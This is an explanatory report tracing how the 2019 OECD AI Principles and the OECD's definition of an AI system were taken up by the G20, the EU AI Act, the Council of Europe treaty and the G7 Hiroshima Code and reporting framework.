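# How the OECD AI Principles influenced later AI governance frameworks

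## What the OECD agreed in 2019 and how a non-binding text can spread

The OECD AI Principles are an international standard for artificial intelligence (AI) that 42 governments adopted in Paris on 22 May 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), founded in 1961, is an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries whose officials compare policies and agree on common standards. Five of the ten principles are for the people and organisations that build and use AI systems, and the other five are recommendations for governments. They are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which also defines the main terms. It was the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves. Lawmakers and diplomats have since drawn on it for European Union law, a Council of Europe treaty, G7 commitments and United Nations texts,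 though its influence on each varies considerably.

An OECD Council Recommendation is not legally binding, and no court can enforce it. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) explain that the Council consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. The Council can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation carries a political commitment and the expectation that Adherents "will do their best to implement" it. An Adherent is a government that has formally signed up, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. Lawyers call such agreements soft law.

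The *Annual Update on OECD Standard-Setting* (OECD, 2025) counts 270 instruments in force, the vast majority of them non-binding. It argues that governments implement them anyway because they rest on evidence, members adopt them by consensus, and the OECD follows up with toolkits and periodic reviews. This is the view of the OECD's own legal directorate, so it should be read with some caution, but the follow-up on AI is easy to see. The Council told its digital policy committee to report on implementation within five years. Twice a year, the OECD also invites national contact points to describe their AI policies in a structured survey. By January 2024 the resulting database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, many more than had adhered to the Principles. Officials who fill in the survey have to describe national policy in the OECD's categories, even if the policy itself uses different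 terms.

Adherence can also help a country enter the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that joined forces with the OECD in 2024. The partnership expects new members to show their commitment to the Recommendation by adhering to it, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 and entered the partnership in February 2026. Adherence also demands little of governments, because phrases such as "as appropriate" and "consistent with the state of art" appear throughout the text and let each government decide how far a given principle applies.

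### Who wrote it

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (called the Digital Policy Committee since 2024) agreed to convene experts to scope possible principles, with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019. The resulting expert group, AIGO, was informal and had more than 50 members. The OECD's list of participants has officials or nominees from 23 countries. Three of these, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were neither OECD members nor early Adherents. Nobody on the list represented China. The group also included privacy campaigners and people from trade unions, IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. The experts met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February.

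Government delegates then took over. Working from the experts' final document, the committee drafted the Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved a final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council adopted it in May. "AIGO-drafted" is therefore a loose description. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the group, put the division of labour more exactly: the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the principles, as the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) has it. In practice the line was blurrier than the procedure suggests, since Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the committee that settled the text. (The acronym is a trap, too. In 2022 the OECD created a Working Party on AI Governance, a standing body of government delegates, and also calls it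 AIGO. It had no part in the 2019 text.)

The expert group's own paper, the OECD's *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019), shows most clearly what the experts contributed. The group mainly produced a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life, with a separate subgroup for each. OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), a set of slides, preserves the fuller 2019 account, in which an AI system works in three steps. It perceives an environment through data or other input, abstracts those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to formulate options for outcomes. AI textbooks already described machines that perceive and act, and the experts gave policymakers a version they could agree on. The Recommendation shortened that version to a definition that left out the three steps.

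The lifecycle framework survived more fully. In the 2019 text it has four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The Recommendation defines an "AI actor" as anyone who plays an active part in the lifecycle, so the phases determine whom most of the principles address. A firm that only operates a system somebody else built is an AI actor, with duties that fit its role.

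The experts probably also shaped the five-part structure. The OECD's book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) lists five priorities for human-centred AI that match the five principles one for one, and describes them as "building on the work" of the group. That wording does not establish who decided on five.

### The ten principles and the 2024 revision

The headings below are those of the text as adopted in 2019, each with one of the demands that stood under it.

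For those who build, use or are affected by AI:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: direct AI towards such ends as reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: build in safeguards such as the capacity for a human being to make the decision.
3. Transparency and explainability: enable people whom a system has adversely affected to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.
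4. Robustness, security and safety: keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse what the system did.
5. Accountability: answer for the proper functioning of the system, according to one's role.

For governments:

1. Investing in AI research and development: consider long-term public funding, including for open and representative datasets.
2. Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI: consider promoting data trusts and similar ways to share data safely and legally.
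3. Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI: consider controlled environments in which developers can test systems before scaling them up.
4. Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation: support workers whom AI displaces, for instance through training.
5. International co-operation for trustworthy AI: promote global technical standards that rest on consensus among many kinds of stakeholder.

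Most of what the principles ask for is general enough that few governments would object. The more specific demands include the right to challenge an AI system's outcome, which is part of the transparency principle, and the duty to manage risk systematically at every phase of the system's lifecycle.

Governments have amended the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 they updated the definition of an AI system, and on 3 May 2024 they revised the principles themselves. The second revision built on the *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024), which judged the text fit for purpose overall but in need of updating, mainly because of generative AI. Under the revised principles, AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting freedom of expression. They should also guard against misuse, whether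 intentional or not, and against uses outside a system's intended purpose. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or retire it safely. Governments should work together to make their AI rules interoperable, so that an organisation can comply with several sets of rules without starting afresh each time. The revision also added an explicit mention of environmental sustainability and moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle.

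The 2024 text replaced the 2019 phrase "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight". "Human agency and oversight" is the name of the first requirement in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group advising the European Commission published in April 2019. The shared wording suggests EU influence, but the OECD's summary of the revision gives no source for the phrase.

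The number of Adherents has grown slowly. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first 42 as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica later became members. By December 2023 Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had also adhered, bringing the total to 46, and the OECD's overview of the principles now gives 47. The Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) gives ten non-member Adherents, which would imply a total of 48, but adding Saudi Arabia to the OECD's own December 2023 list makes 47.

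### The G20 text

The OECD Recommendation was first reused within weeks, when the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" taken from it at their June 2019 summit in Osaka. Six G20 countries had not adhered to the OECD text at the time: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

China's acceptance was the most striking, because it joined in welcoming much the same text a month after commentators had presented the principles as a contrast to Chinese practice. The May 2019 news article *America and its economic allies have announced five “democratic” principles for AI* pointed out that China is not in the OECD and that the principles seemed at odds with its use of face recognition and its surveillance of ethnic groups.

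Accepting the G20 text did not make the six governments Adherents to the OECD Recommendation, so they were not expected to do their best to implement it and were not included in the OECD's reviews of implementation. In the text, G20 members "support" the five principles but only "take note" of the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage stops short of endorsing them. (Later OECD publications sometimes replace the leaders' "welcomed" with "endorsed".) Saudi Arabia took another six years to adhere. The Osaka summit did show that governments well outside the OECD could accept this language, which made it a safer starting point for later negotiations, but it is not evidence that any of those governments changed how they use AI.

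### Four tests of influence

The OECD's influence is unusually clear in the G20 case. It is harder to establish in most others, partly because so many AI documents call for transparency, fairness and accountability that any two will look related. The OECD's 2024 report found "significant commonalities" between national AI strategies and its principles by mapping the strategies onto the principles. This method would find common ground even if nobody drafting the strategies had read the Recommendation. Four tests help to distinguish borrowing from resemblance.

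- Explicit citation: does the later document, or its drafters, name the OECD text? A citation proves that the drafters knew of it. It proves less about what they took, since preambles often list earlier texts as a courtesy.
- Shared wording: do the two texts have distinctive phrases or an unusual structure in common? The word "accountability" counts for nothing here, whereas a whole sentence counts for a lot.
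- Order in time: did the OECD wording exist first, and in the right version? A document from 2021 that provides for overriding a harmful system cannot have taken the idea from an OECD clause of 2024.
- No likelier common source: could both texts have drawn on a third, or on the same people?

The Osaka leaders' declaration describes the G20 principles as drawn from the OECD Recommendation, so the claim does not rest on the OECD's word alone. The wording confirms this, because the G20 text reproduces the OECD's five principles and five recommendations under the same headings and in the same order. The dates also fit, since the Osaka summit took place about five weeks after the Council adopted the Recommendation. Governments had planned to take the principles to the summit, as Public Finance Focus' *AI 'must put people first'* (2019) reported in May that they would be on the agenda.

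It is harder to determine whether the OECD and G20 texts had a common source. Nothing in the European guidelines of April 2019, which set out seven requirements, would have led the G20 to the OECD's ten headings. The guidelines do predate both texts and share much of their vocabulary, including the phrase "trustworthy AI", and two European Commission officials sat in the AIGO expert group. Japan is a more interesting candidate because it hosted the G20 that year and two Japanese professors had been members of the expert group. Some of what the G20 took from the OECD may therefore have been Japanese to begin with. If so, the OECD would still be the source of the G20's text, though not of every idea in it.

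## The definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty

The G20 adopted the OECD's text almost whole, while European lawmakers took mainly one sentence, the definition of an AI system, and gave it legal force. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. Its rules for AI systems apply only to those that meet the definition in Article 3(1), so a firm whose product falls outside it has no duties under those rules, even if the product does serious harm. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. In *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission calls the definition "decisive" for understanding what the Act covers. A definition in a Recommendation can stay vague at the edges because no court will have to apply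 it, but under a regulation backed by fines someone eventually has to decide whether a product such as a spreadsheet counts as an AI system.

### Six versions of one sentence

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can affect real or virtual environments by making predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It added in a second sentence that AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council rewrote both sentences, and the OECD explained each change in a post on its AI policy site.

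The OECD's revised definition allows a system's objectives to be explicit or implicit. For example, a self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules has the implicit objective of protecting lives, which its programmers never write down. A large language model learns its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from human feedback on its answers. The verb "infers" refers to computing an output from an input, as when an image classifier uses a neural network to turn pixels into a label. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition includes generative AI, although it considers text and images to be technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision already. It replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" environments implied that virtual ones were not real. It also added adaptiveness because some systems continue to change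 after deployment.

| Text | Objectives | Inference | Outputs | Environment | Autonomy | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | none | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | none |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "human-defined" | none | "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "the environments they interact with" | none | none |
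| Parliament's text, March 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | none | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | none |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers, from the input it receives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual" | systems "vary in their levels" | systems vary in it |
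| AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers, from the input it receives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| Framework Convention, Article 2, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers, from the input it receives" | "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions" | "physical or virtual" | systems "vary in their levels" | systems vary in it |

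### Who borrowed from whom

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it already had a definition from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which it had appointed. In April 2019 the group had described AI systems as software, and possibly hardware, that pursues a complex goal by perceiving its environment, reasoning about data and choosing the best action. The Commission used little of this definition. Its proposal instead used the OECD's phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and the OECD's three types of output, a match too close to be a coincidence.

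The Commission also made changes. It limited AI systems to software built with techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches, and it listed "content" first among the outputs. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) quoted this wording that April, more than two and a half years before the OECD added "content" to its own definition, so the OECD cannot have been the source of the word. The OECD did not necessarily get it from the Commission either, because by 2023 chatbots had given everyone drafting a definition the same reason to mention generated text.

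A comment on the proposal, in a paper from the Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers negotiate, warned that the rules might miss AI systems built purely in hardware. The ministers' own version of December 2022 dropped the restriction to software and described a system that "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives". The OECD added "infers" to its formal definition eleven months later, but its expert group had already referred to "model inference" in 2019, in the longer account of an AI system that the Recommendation cut down. The idea may well have started with those experts, passed into the EU negotiations and then returned to the OECD.

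In March 2023 the European Parliament's negotiators agreed on a definition much closer to the OECD's 2019 wording, including "machine-based" and the phrase about varying levels of autonomy. Two notable differences were its references to "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical" environments. The OECD adopted both changes eight months later.

The adoption dates don't establish whether the OECD took the phrase "explicit or implicit" from Parliament. Parliament adopted its version first, but OECD delegates had been discussing changes since November 2022, four months before that version. EU negotiators could easily have known which phrases the OECD was considering, since 22 of the EU's 27 governments were OECD members and the Commission takes part in the OECD's work. The OECD's working drafts from that winter might show who wrote the phrase first.

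The OECD has been fairly open about adjusting its text to fit rules made elsewhere. Its members were already preparing the five-year report on the Recommendation, but agreed to update the definition "urgently" before finishing it. Their aims included technical accuracy and encouraging alignment with regulation then under way internationally, "including in the European Union and Japan", which the OECD expected would also reinforce its own standing. The OECD chose the word "physical" partly to match "other international processes", which it did not name, though the European Parliament's text is an obvious candidate.

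EU negotiators reached an informal agreement on the Act on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, a month after the OECD Council's decision. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* had reported that the OECD expected the Act to use its wording. The Act uses most of it, including the exact clause "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which was in neither Parliament's nor the ministers' earlier versions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". Most likely, overlapping groups of officials revised the OECD's 2019 definition in Paris and Brussels at the same time, and the EU then adopted most of the OECD's version.

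The OECD slightly overstated the match when it told its Council in April 2024 that the EU AI Act "adopted the updated OECD definition". The Act keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just dropped because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. In the OECD's version, AI systems differ in autonomy. The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition under the Act, so a system that people operate entirely by hand is not an AI system. Adaptiveness is optional, because the Act says only that a system "may" exhibit it.

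### A route planner, a bread forecast and a chess computer

Definitions with almost identical wording can cover different systems. For example, a supermarket chain might use one program to plan delivery routes by searching possible orders of stops for the cheapest. It might use another to predict how many loaves a shop will sell tomorrow by averaging past sales.

The OECD would almost certainly count the route planner as an AI system. Its digital policy committee approved an explanatory memorandum on the new definition on 15 December 2023, and *What is AI?*, an OECD post about the memorandum, lists planning algorithms alongside simple classifiers among systems with explicit objectives. It is less clear that the bread forecast counts, but a program that derives a figure from past data and uses it to make a prediction fits the definition's wording. The OECD describes the definition as inclusive,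 covering systems "ranging from simple to complex". It adds that a simple system can still carry risk, although its developers may find it easier to show that it is safe.

The European Commission approved its own guidelines on the definition of an AI system in draft on 6 February 2025 and issued the final text that July. One of their examples of a system outside the definition is a program that forecasts demand in a shop. The Commission accepts that such a program may technically rely on machine learning, but excludes it because a basic statistical rule performs as well.

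The route planner is harder to classify. The Commission counts search and optimisation methods among the techniques that can make a system AI, but it excludes classical heuristics (fixed rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer) and programs that only speed up established optimisation methods. The definition would probably cover a planner that reasons from encoded knowledge about roads, vehicles and delivery times, but probably not one that always chooses the nearest unvisited stop.

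The OECD and the Commission disagree most plainly over chess programs. The OECD uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, as an example of a system that can reason without having learned from experience. Engineers gave it the rules, and its good moves came largely from a "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that works much as Deep Blue did, using minimax (a method of searching through possible moves and replies) and a formula for judging positions.

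Article 3(1) does not mention a system's performance or how long a method has been in use, yet the Commission uses both in its guidelines to decide which systems are too basic to count as AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected within a day of the draft's approval, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(1) means. The Commission has some support from the OECD, which accepts that lawmakers may need extra criteria to narrow the definition in a particular context.

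The OECD and the European Commission interpret "infers" similarly. Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model. The OECD extends the term to the building stage, when developers derive a model from data, and the Commission also reads Article 3(1) of the AI Act as referring to that stage. The Commission cites the OECD's memorandum for dividing a system's life into building and use.

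How much the exclusions matter depends on what a program is for. The Commission says that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, so the supermarket would probably have no obligations for either program even if both counted as AI systems. The exclusions matter more if a simple scoring formula helps to decide who receives public benefits, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. The OECD's principles would apply to that formula, but under the Commission's reading it might fall outside the Act.

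### What the Act took from elsewhere

Outside the definition, the Act owes the OECD much less. Recital 27 traces its ethical principles to the High-Level Expert Group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 and restates that group's seven requirements by name:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
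- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The recital does not mention the OECD. The Act's wording also suggests that it drew on the expert group, because its articles on high-risk systems cover data governance and human oversight, terms that appear in the group's headings but in none of the OECD's 2019 headings. The OECD may have had some influence, since its five principles overlap in substance with the group's seven and Commission officials knew both lists, but the lawmakers named the group's earlier list as their source.

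The Act's enforcement system has no OECD counterpart. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour and then treat them worse in unrelated settings. High-risk uses such as recruitment are subject to requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems, including chatbots, the only duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The OECD asks those who build and use AI to manage risk throughout a system's life, but it sets no tiers and prohibits nothing. It also cannot fine anyone, whereas a company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a penalty of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* points out that regulators elsewhere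 had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU "opted for binding rules instead".

The definition and the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The same regulation added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, and these bans also have no OECD precedent.

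### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, was more explicit about borrowing from the OECD. Its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty's explanatory report describes the definition in Article 2 as "drawn from the latest revised definition adopted by the OECD" (Council of Europe, 2024). The drafters cited the quality of the OECD's work and their hope that common terms would help countries apply several agreements consistently. OECD representatives also took part in the negotiations. The treaty repeats both sentences of the OECD's 2023 definition with only trivial changes, such as "may influence" for "can influence". The citation, matching wording and order of dates make this as clear a case of borrowing as the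 G20 text.

The treaty's explanatory report also credits recent OECD work for its account of the AI system lifecycle. It lists eight activities, from planning and design through data collection, development, testing, supply, deployment and operation to retirement. The lifecycle in the 2019 Recommendation ended at operation and monitoring, so the drafters were following the OECD's later work. They gave the list as examples in the report and left it out of the treaty because the activities may change with the technology.

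The treaty's drafters took their definition from the OECD, but their description of what it leaves out came from the EU. The explanatory report contrasts AI systems with "simpler traditional software systems" that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Those phrases are also in recital 12 of the AI Act, whose text Parliament had approved two months before the Council of Europe adopted the treaty. The drafters also let each country specify the definition further in its own law, but "without limiting its scope". The Commission's exclusion of simple predictors may be hard to reconcile with that condition now that the EU has ratified the treaty, although the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation.

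The treaty's principles are much harder to trace to the OECD, because the vocabulary they share with the OECD's principles is not distinctive enough to show borrowing. The negotiators took the OECD Recommendation into account, but also texts from UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency), the G7, the EU and the Council of Europe itself, and they were instructed to build on the Council of Europe's own human rights standards. Four of the treaty's seven principles closely resemble OECD principles: transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, and reliability. Two more, on human dignity and individual autonomy and on privacy, cover values that the OECD includes in its second principle. The last, on safe innovation, encourages controlled testing environments, as does the OECD's third recommendation to governments. The OECD's first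 principle, on inclusive growth, has no equivalent in the treaty, which is consistent with the treaty not expressly regulating the economic side of AI.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and by late November 2026 it had two. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

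Once the treaty is in force, governments will have some choice about how it affects private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine has said that it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU intends to implement the treaty through the AI Act. The treaty will therefore affect companies in the EU mainly through the Act's version of the OECD definition, which already has legal force.

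## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD's reporting framework

While European negotiators were finishing two binding texts, the G7, a forum of seven wealthy democracies in which the EU also takes part, wrote a voluntary one for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, as RTÉ reported at the time. The work became known as the Hiroshima AI Process.

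The OECD helped set the G7's agenda. It surveyed G7 governments on generative AI and published the results on 7 September in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). G7 ministers welcomed the report as a first step and said that the risks and opportunities it identified would inform their later work. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed a set of Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct. In December ministers combined both with the OECD report and joint projects in a single policy framework.

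The second paragraph of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* describes the principles as a living document meant "to build on the existing OECD AI Principles" in response to recent developments. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the sentence almost word for word. The two documents share 11 headings, and the Code adds detail under most of them. For example, it lists dangers that developers should test for, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

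### Where the 11 actions came from

The voluntary commitments that the White House announced on 21 July 2023, midway through the process, fit better than the OECD Principles as a source for much of the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these commitments. The table compares the Code's actions with the OECD's 2019 text and the commitments.

| Code action | Closest OECD text of 2019 | US commitment of July 2023 |
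|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess and reduce risks before and during deployment | Risk management at every phase of the lifecycle | Internal and external security testing before release |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment | The same, in the operation and monitoring phase | Help for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities |
| 3. Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Transparency, in general terms | Nearly the same wording |
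| 4. Share information and report incidents | None specific | Information sharing on managing risks |
| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk policies | Accountability and risk management | None |
| 6. Invest in security, including for model weights | Security, in general terms | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | None on generated content | Watermarking or similar methods |
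| 8. Prioritise research on risks | Investment in research, addressed to governments | Research on societal risks |
| 9. Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | Inclusive growth and sustainable development | AI for society's greatest challenges |
| 10. Advance technical standards | Global standards, addressed to governments | None |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Privacy, within human-centred values | None |

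Eight of the 11 actions have a counterpart among the US commitments, and some of the matches are close to verbatim. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) lists public reporting of "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". The heading of action 3 has "domains" in place of "areas", as does the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Under action 4, developers share information with industry, governments, civil society and academia. The same four appear in the same order in Williams Mullen's *White House Announces Voluntary Commitments from AI Companies* (2023). Action 6 refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", as the American commitments do. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can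 run the model.)

The G7 texts name the OECD and never mention the White House, but much of their wording seems to come from the White House AI commitments. The commitments came out three months before the Code, which is consistent with American influence but doesn't prove it. The United States was also negotiating in the G7 that summer, so wording could have passed both ways between the two efforts. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that Google's Kent Walker, whose company signed the commitments, said they would support the work of the G7 and the OECD.

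Two phrases in the Code almost certainly come from the OECD. Action 1 calls for traceability of "datasets, processes, and decisions", the same three things listed in the OECD's 2019 safety principle. Action 9 refers to "responsible stewardship of trustworthy" AI, the OECD's title for its five principles. The OECD is also the more likely source for the three actions with no American counterpart, but their wording is too general to prove it. Intellectual property, in action 11, was on the G7's own agenda from the start, because the leaders had named it as a topic in May.

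"Build on" fairly describes actions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 10 and most of 11, which give developers more specific versions of what the OECD had already asked for. Actions 4, 6 and 7 are largely new and probably come more from the American commitments than from the OECD.

It is unclear whether the G7 Code influenced the OECD's revision of its principles in May 2024. The OECD added passages on misuse and disinformation, both of which the Code had covered six months earlier, and the G7 governments were all Adherents with a say in the revision. But both bodies were responding to chatbots and image generators, which could explain the overlap. The revision did not include the Code's more distinctive provisions, on watermarking and model weights, which would have been clearer evidence of borrowing. The G7 did give the OECD the job of monitoring the Code.

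### How the Reporting Framework works

The G7 had promised in the Code to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations apply the Code. A pilot of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework followed that summer, with comments from industry, academia and civil society (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

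Version 1 was a questionnaire with 39 open questions in seven sections:

1. how the organisation finds and assesses risks
2. how it reduces those risks and keeps its information secure
3. what it publishes about its systems
4. how it governs itself and responds to incidents
5. how it helps people to recognise AI-generated content
6. what safety research it carries out or pays for
7. how it tries to benefit people and society at large

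An organisation can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that has adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Adherence therefore gives companies a small practical benefit. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, filed a report in February 2025, when Romania was an Adherent but not an OECD member. Infosys could file from India, which has not adhered, because India belongs to the partnership.

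The organisation declares that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat (the OECD's permanent staff) checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but does not assess the substance of the answers. Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire can appear with their logos under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

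The OECD can delist an organisation that turns out to be ineligible, ignores a request for further information or lets more than a year pass without a new report. It can also delist an organisation whose conduct contradicts its report, or whose report was not accurate to the best of the organisation's knowledge. Delisting is the only sanction for a false report, and the secretariat does not look for false reports, so somebody else has to discover them.

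Organisations do not appear to keep strictly to the annual deadline. According to the OECD's public register, at least nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had not filed again by late November 2026, among them Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21. Those that filed in spring 2025 and did renew took more than a year to do so. The OECD may have been partly responsible for the delay, since it was redesigning the questionnaire until May 2026. The overdue organisations' old reports are still on the register.

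### One demand, from principle to answer

The OECD's demand for risk assessment became more specific at each stage. The 2019 Recommendation states that AI actors should manage risk systematically at every phase of the lifecycle. Action 1 of the Code lists specific methods, including independent external testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. It also calls for testing at several checkpoints, particularly before deployment, and for written records of the measures taken.

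In the first section of the questionnaire, organisations describe how they classify, identify and evaluate risks and how they conduct tests, according to Inside Privacy's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices*. The current version also includes questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One very small firm answered that it checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action", as quoted in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*.

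That answer is much more concrete than the OECD principle, but it still only describes a method. A customer would also want to know which products raised concerns and what the firm did about them. A company could pass the secretariat's check by describing its procedures at length, without naming any particular risk in its own products or linking any risk to a safeguard.

### What companies reported in 2025

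Three studies have examined the first round of reports. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, summarised the practices that 20 organisations described. It relied on the organisations' own accounts, so it can't show whether they followed those practices. Later OECD posts count 25 reports, including five published after the study.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, mostly Japanese companies plus four American ones, and then held a consultation meeting. The companies had quite different reasons for taking part. They were concerned about the trade-off between flexible and standardised reports, and they objected when the researchers proposed ranking or scoring them, although a reader who wants to pick the safer supplier needs some basis for comparison. Neither study covered organisations that had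 not taken part.

Bogen and colleagues, mainly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, tried to fill that gap. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. Researchers were the largest group of survey respondents, and about half of respondents knew of the framework only in outline. The survey is not a representative sample of AI companies. The team's analysis of the reports is stronger evidence, and anyone can check it against the originals.

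The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside documents, which companies can change later without updating the report. These differences make it difficult to compare companies.

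Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The questions were partly to blame, since many were about whether an organisation did something, not how. Some of the developers under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail than their resources would have allowed, and referred readers to policy documents they had already published. According to the study's appendix, Microsoft's report was the longest, Anthropic's was ten pages, and that of a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees was nine.

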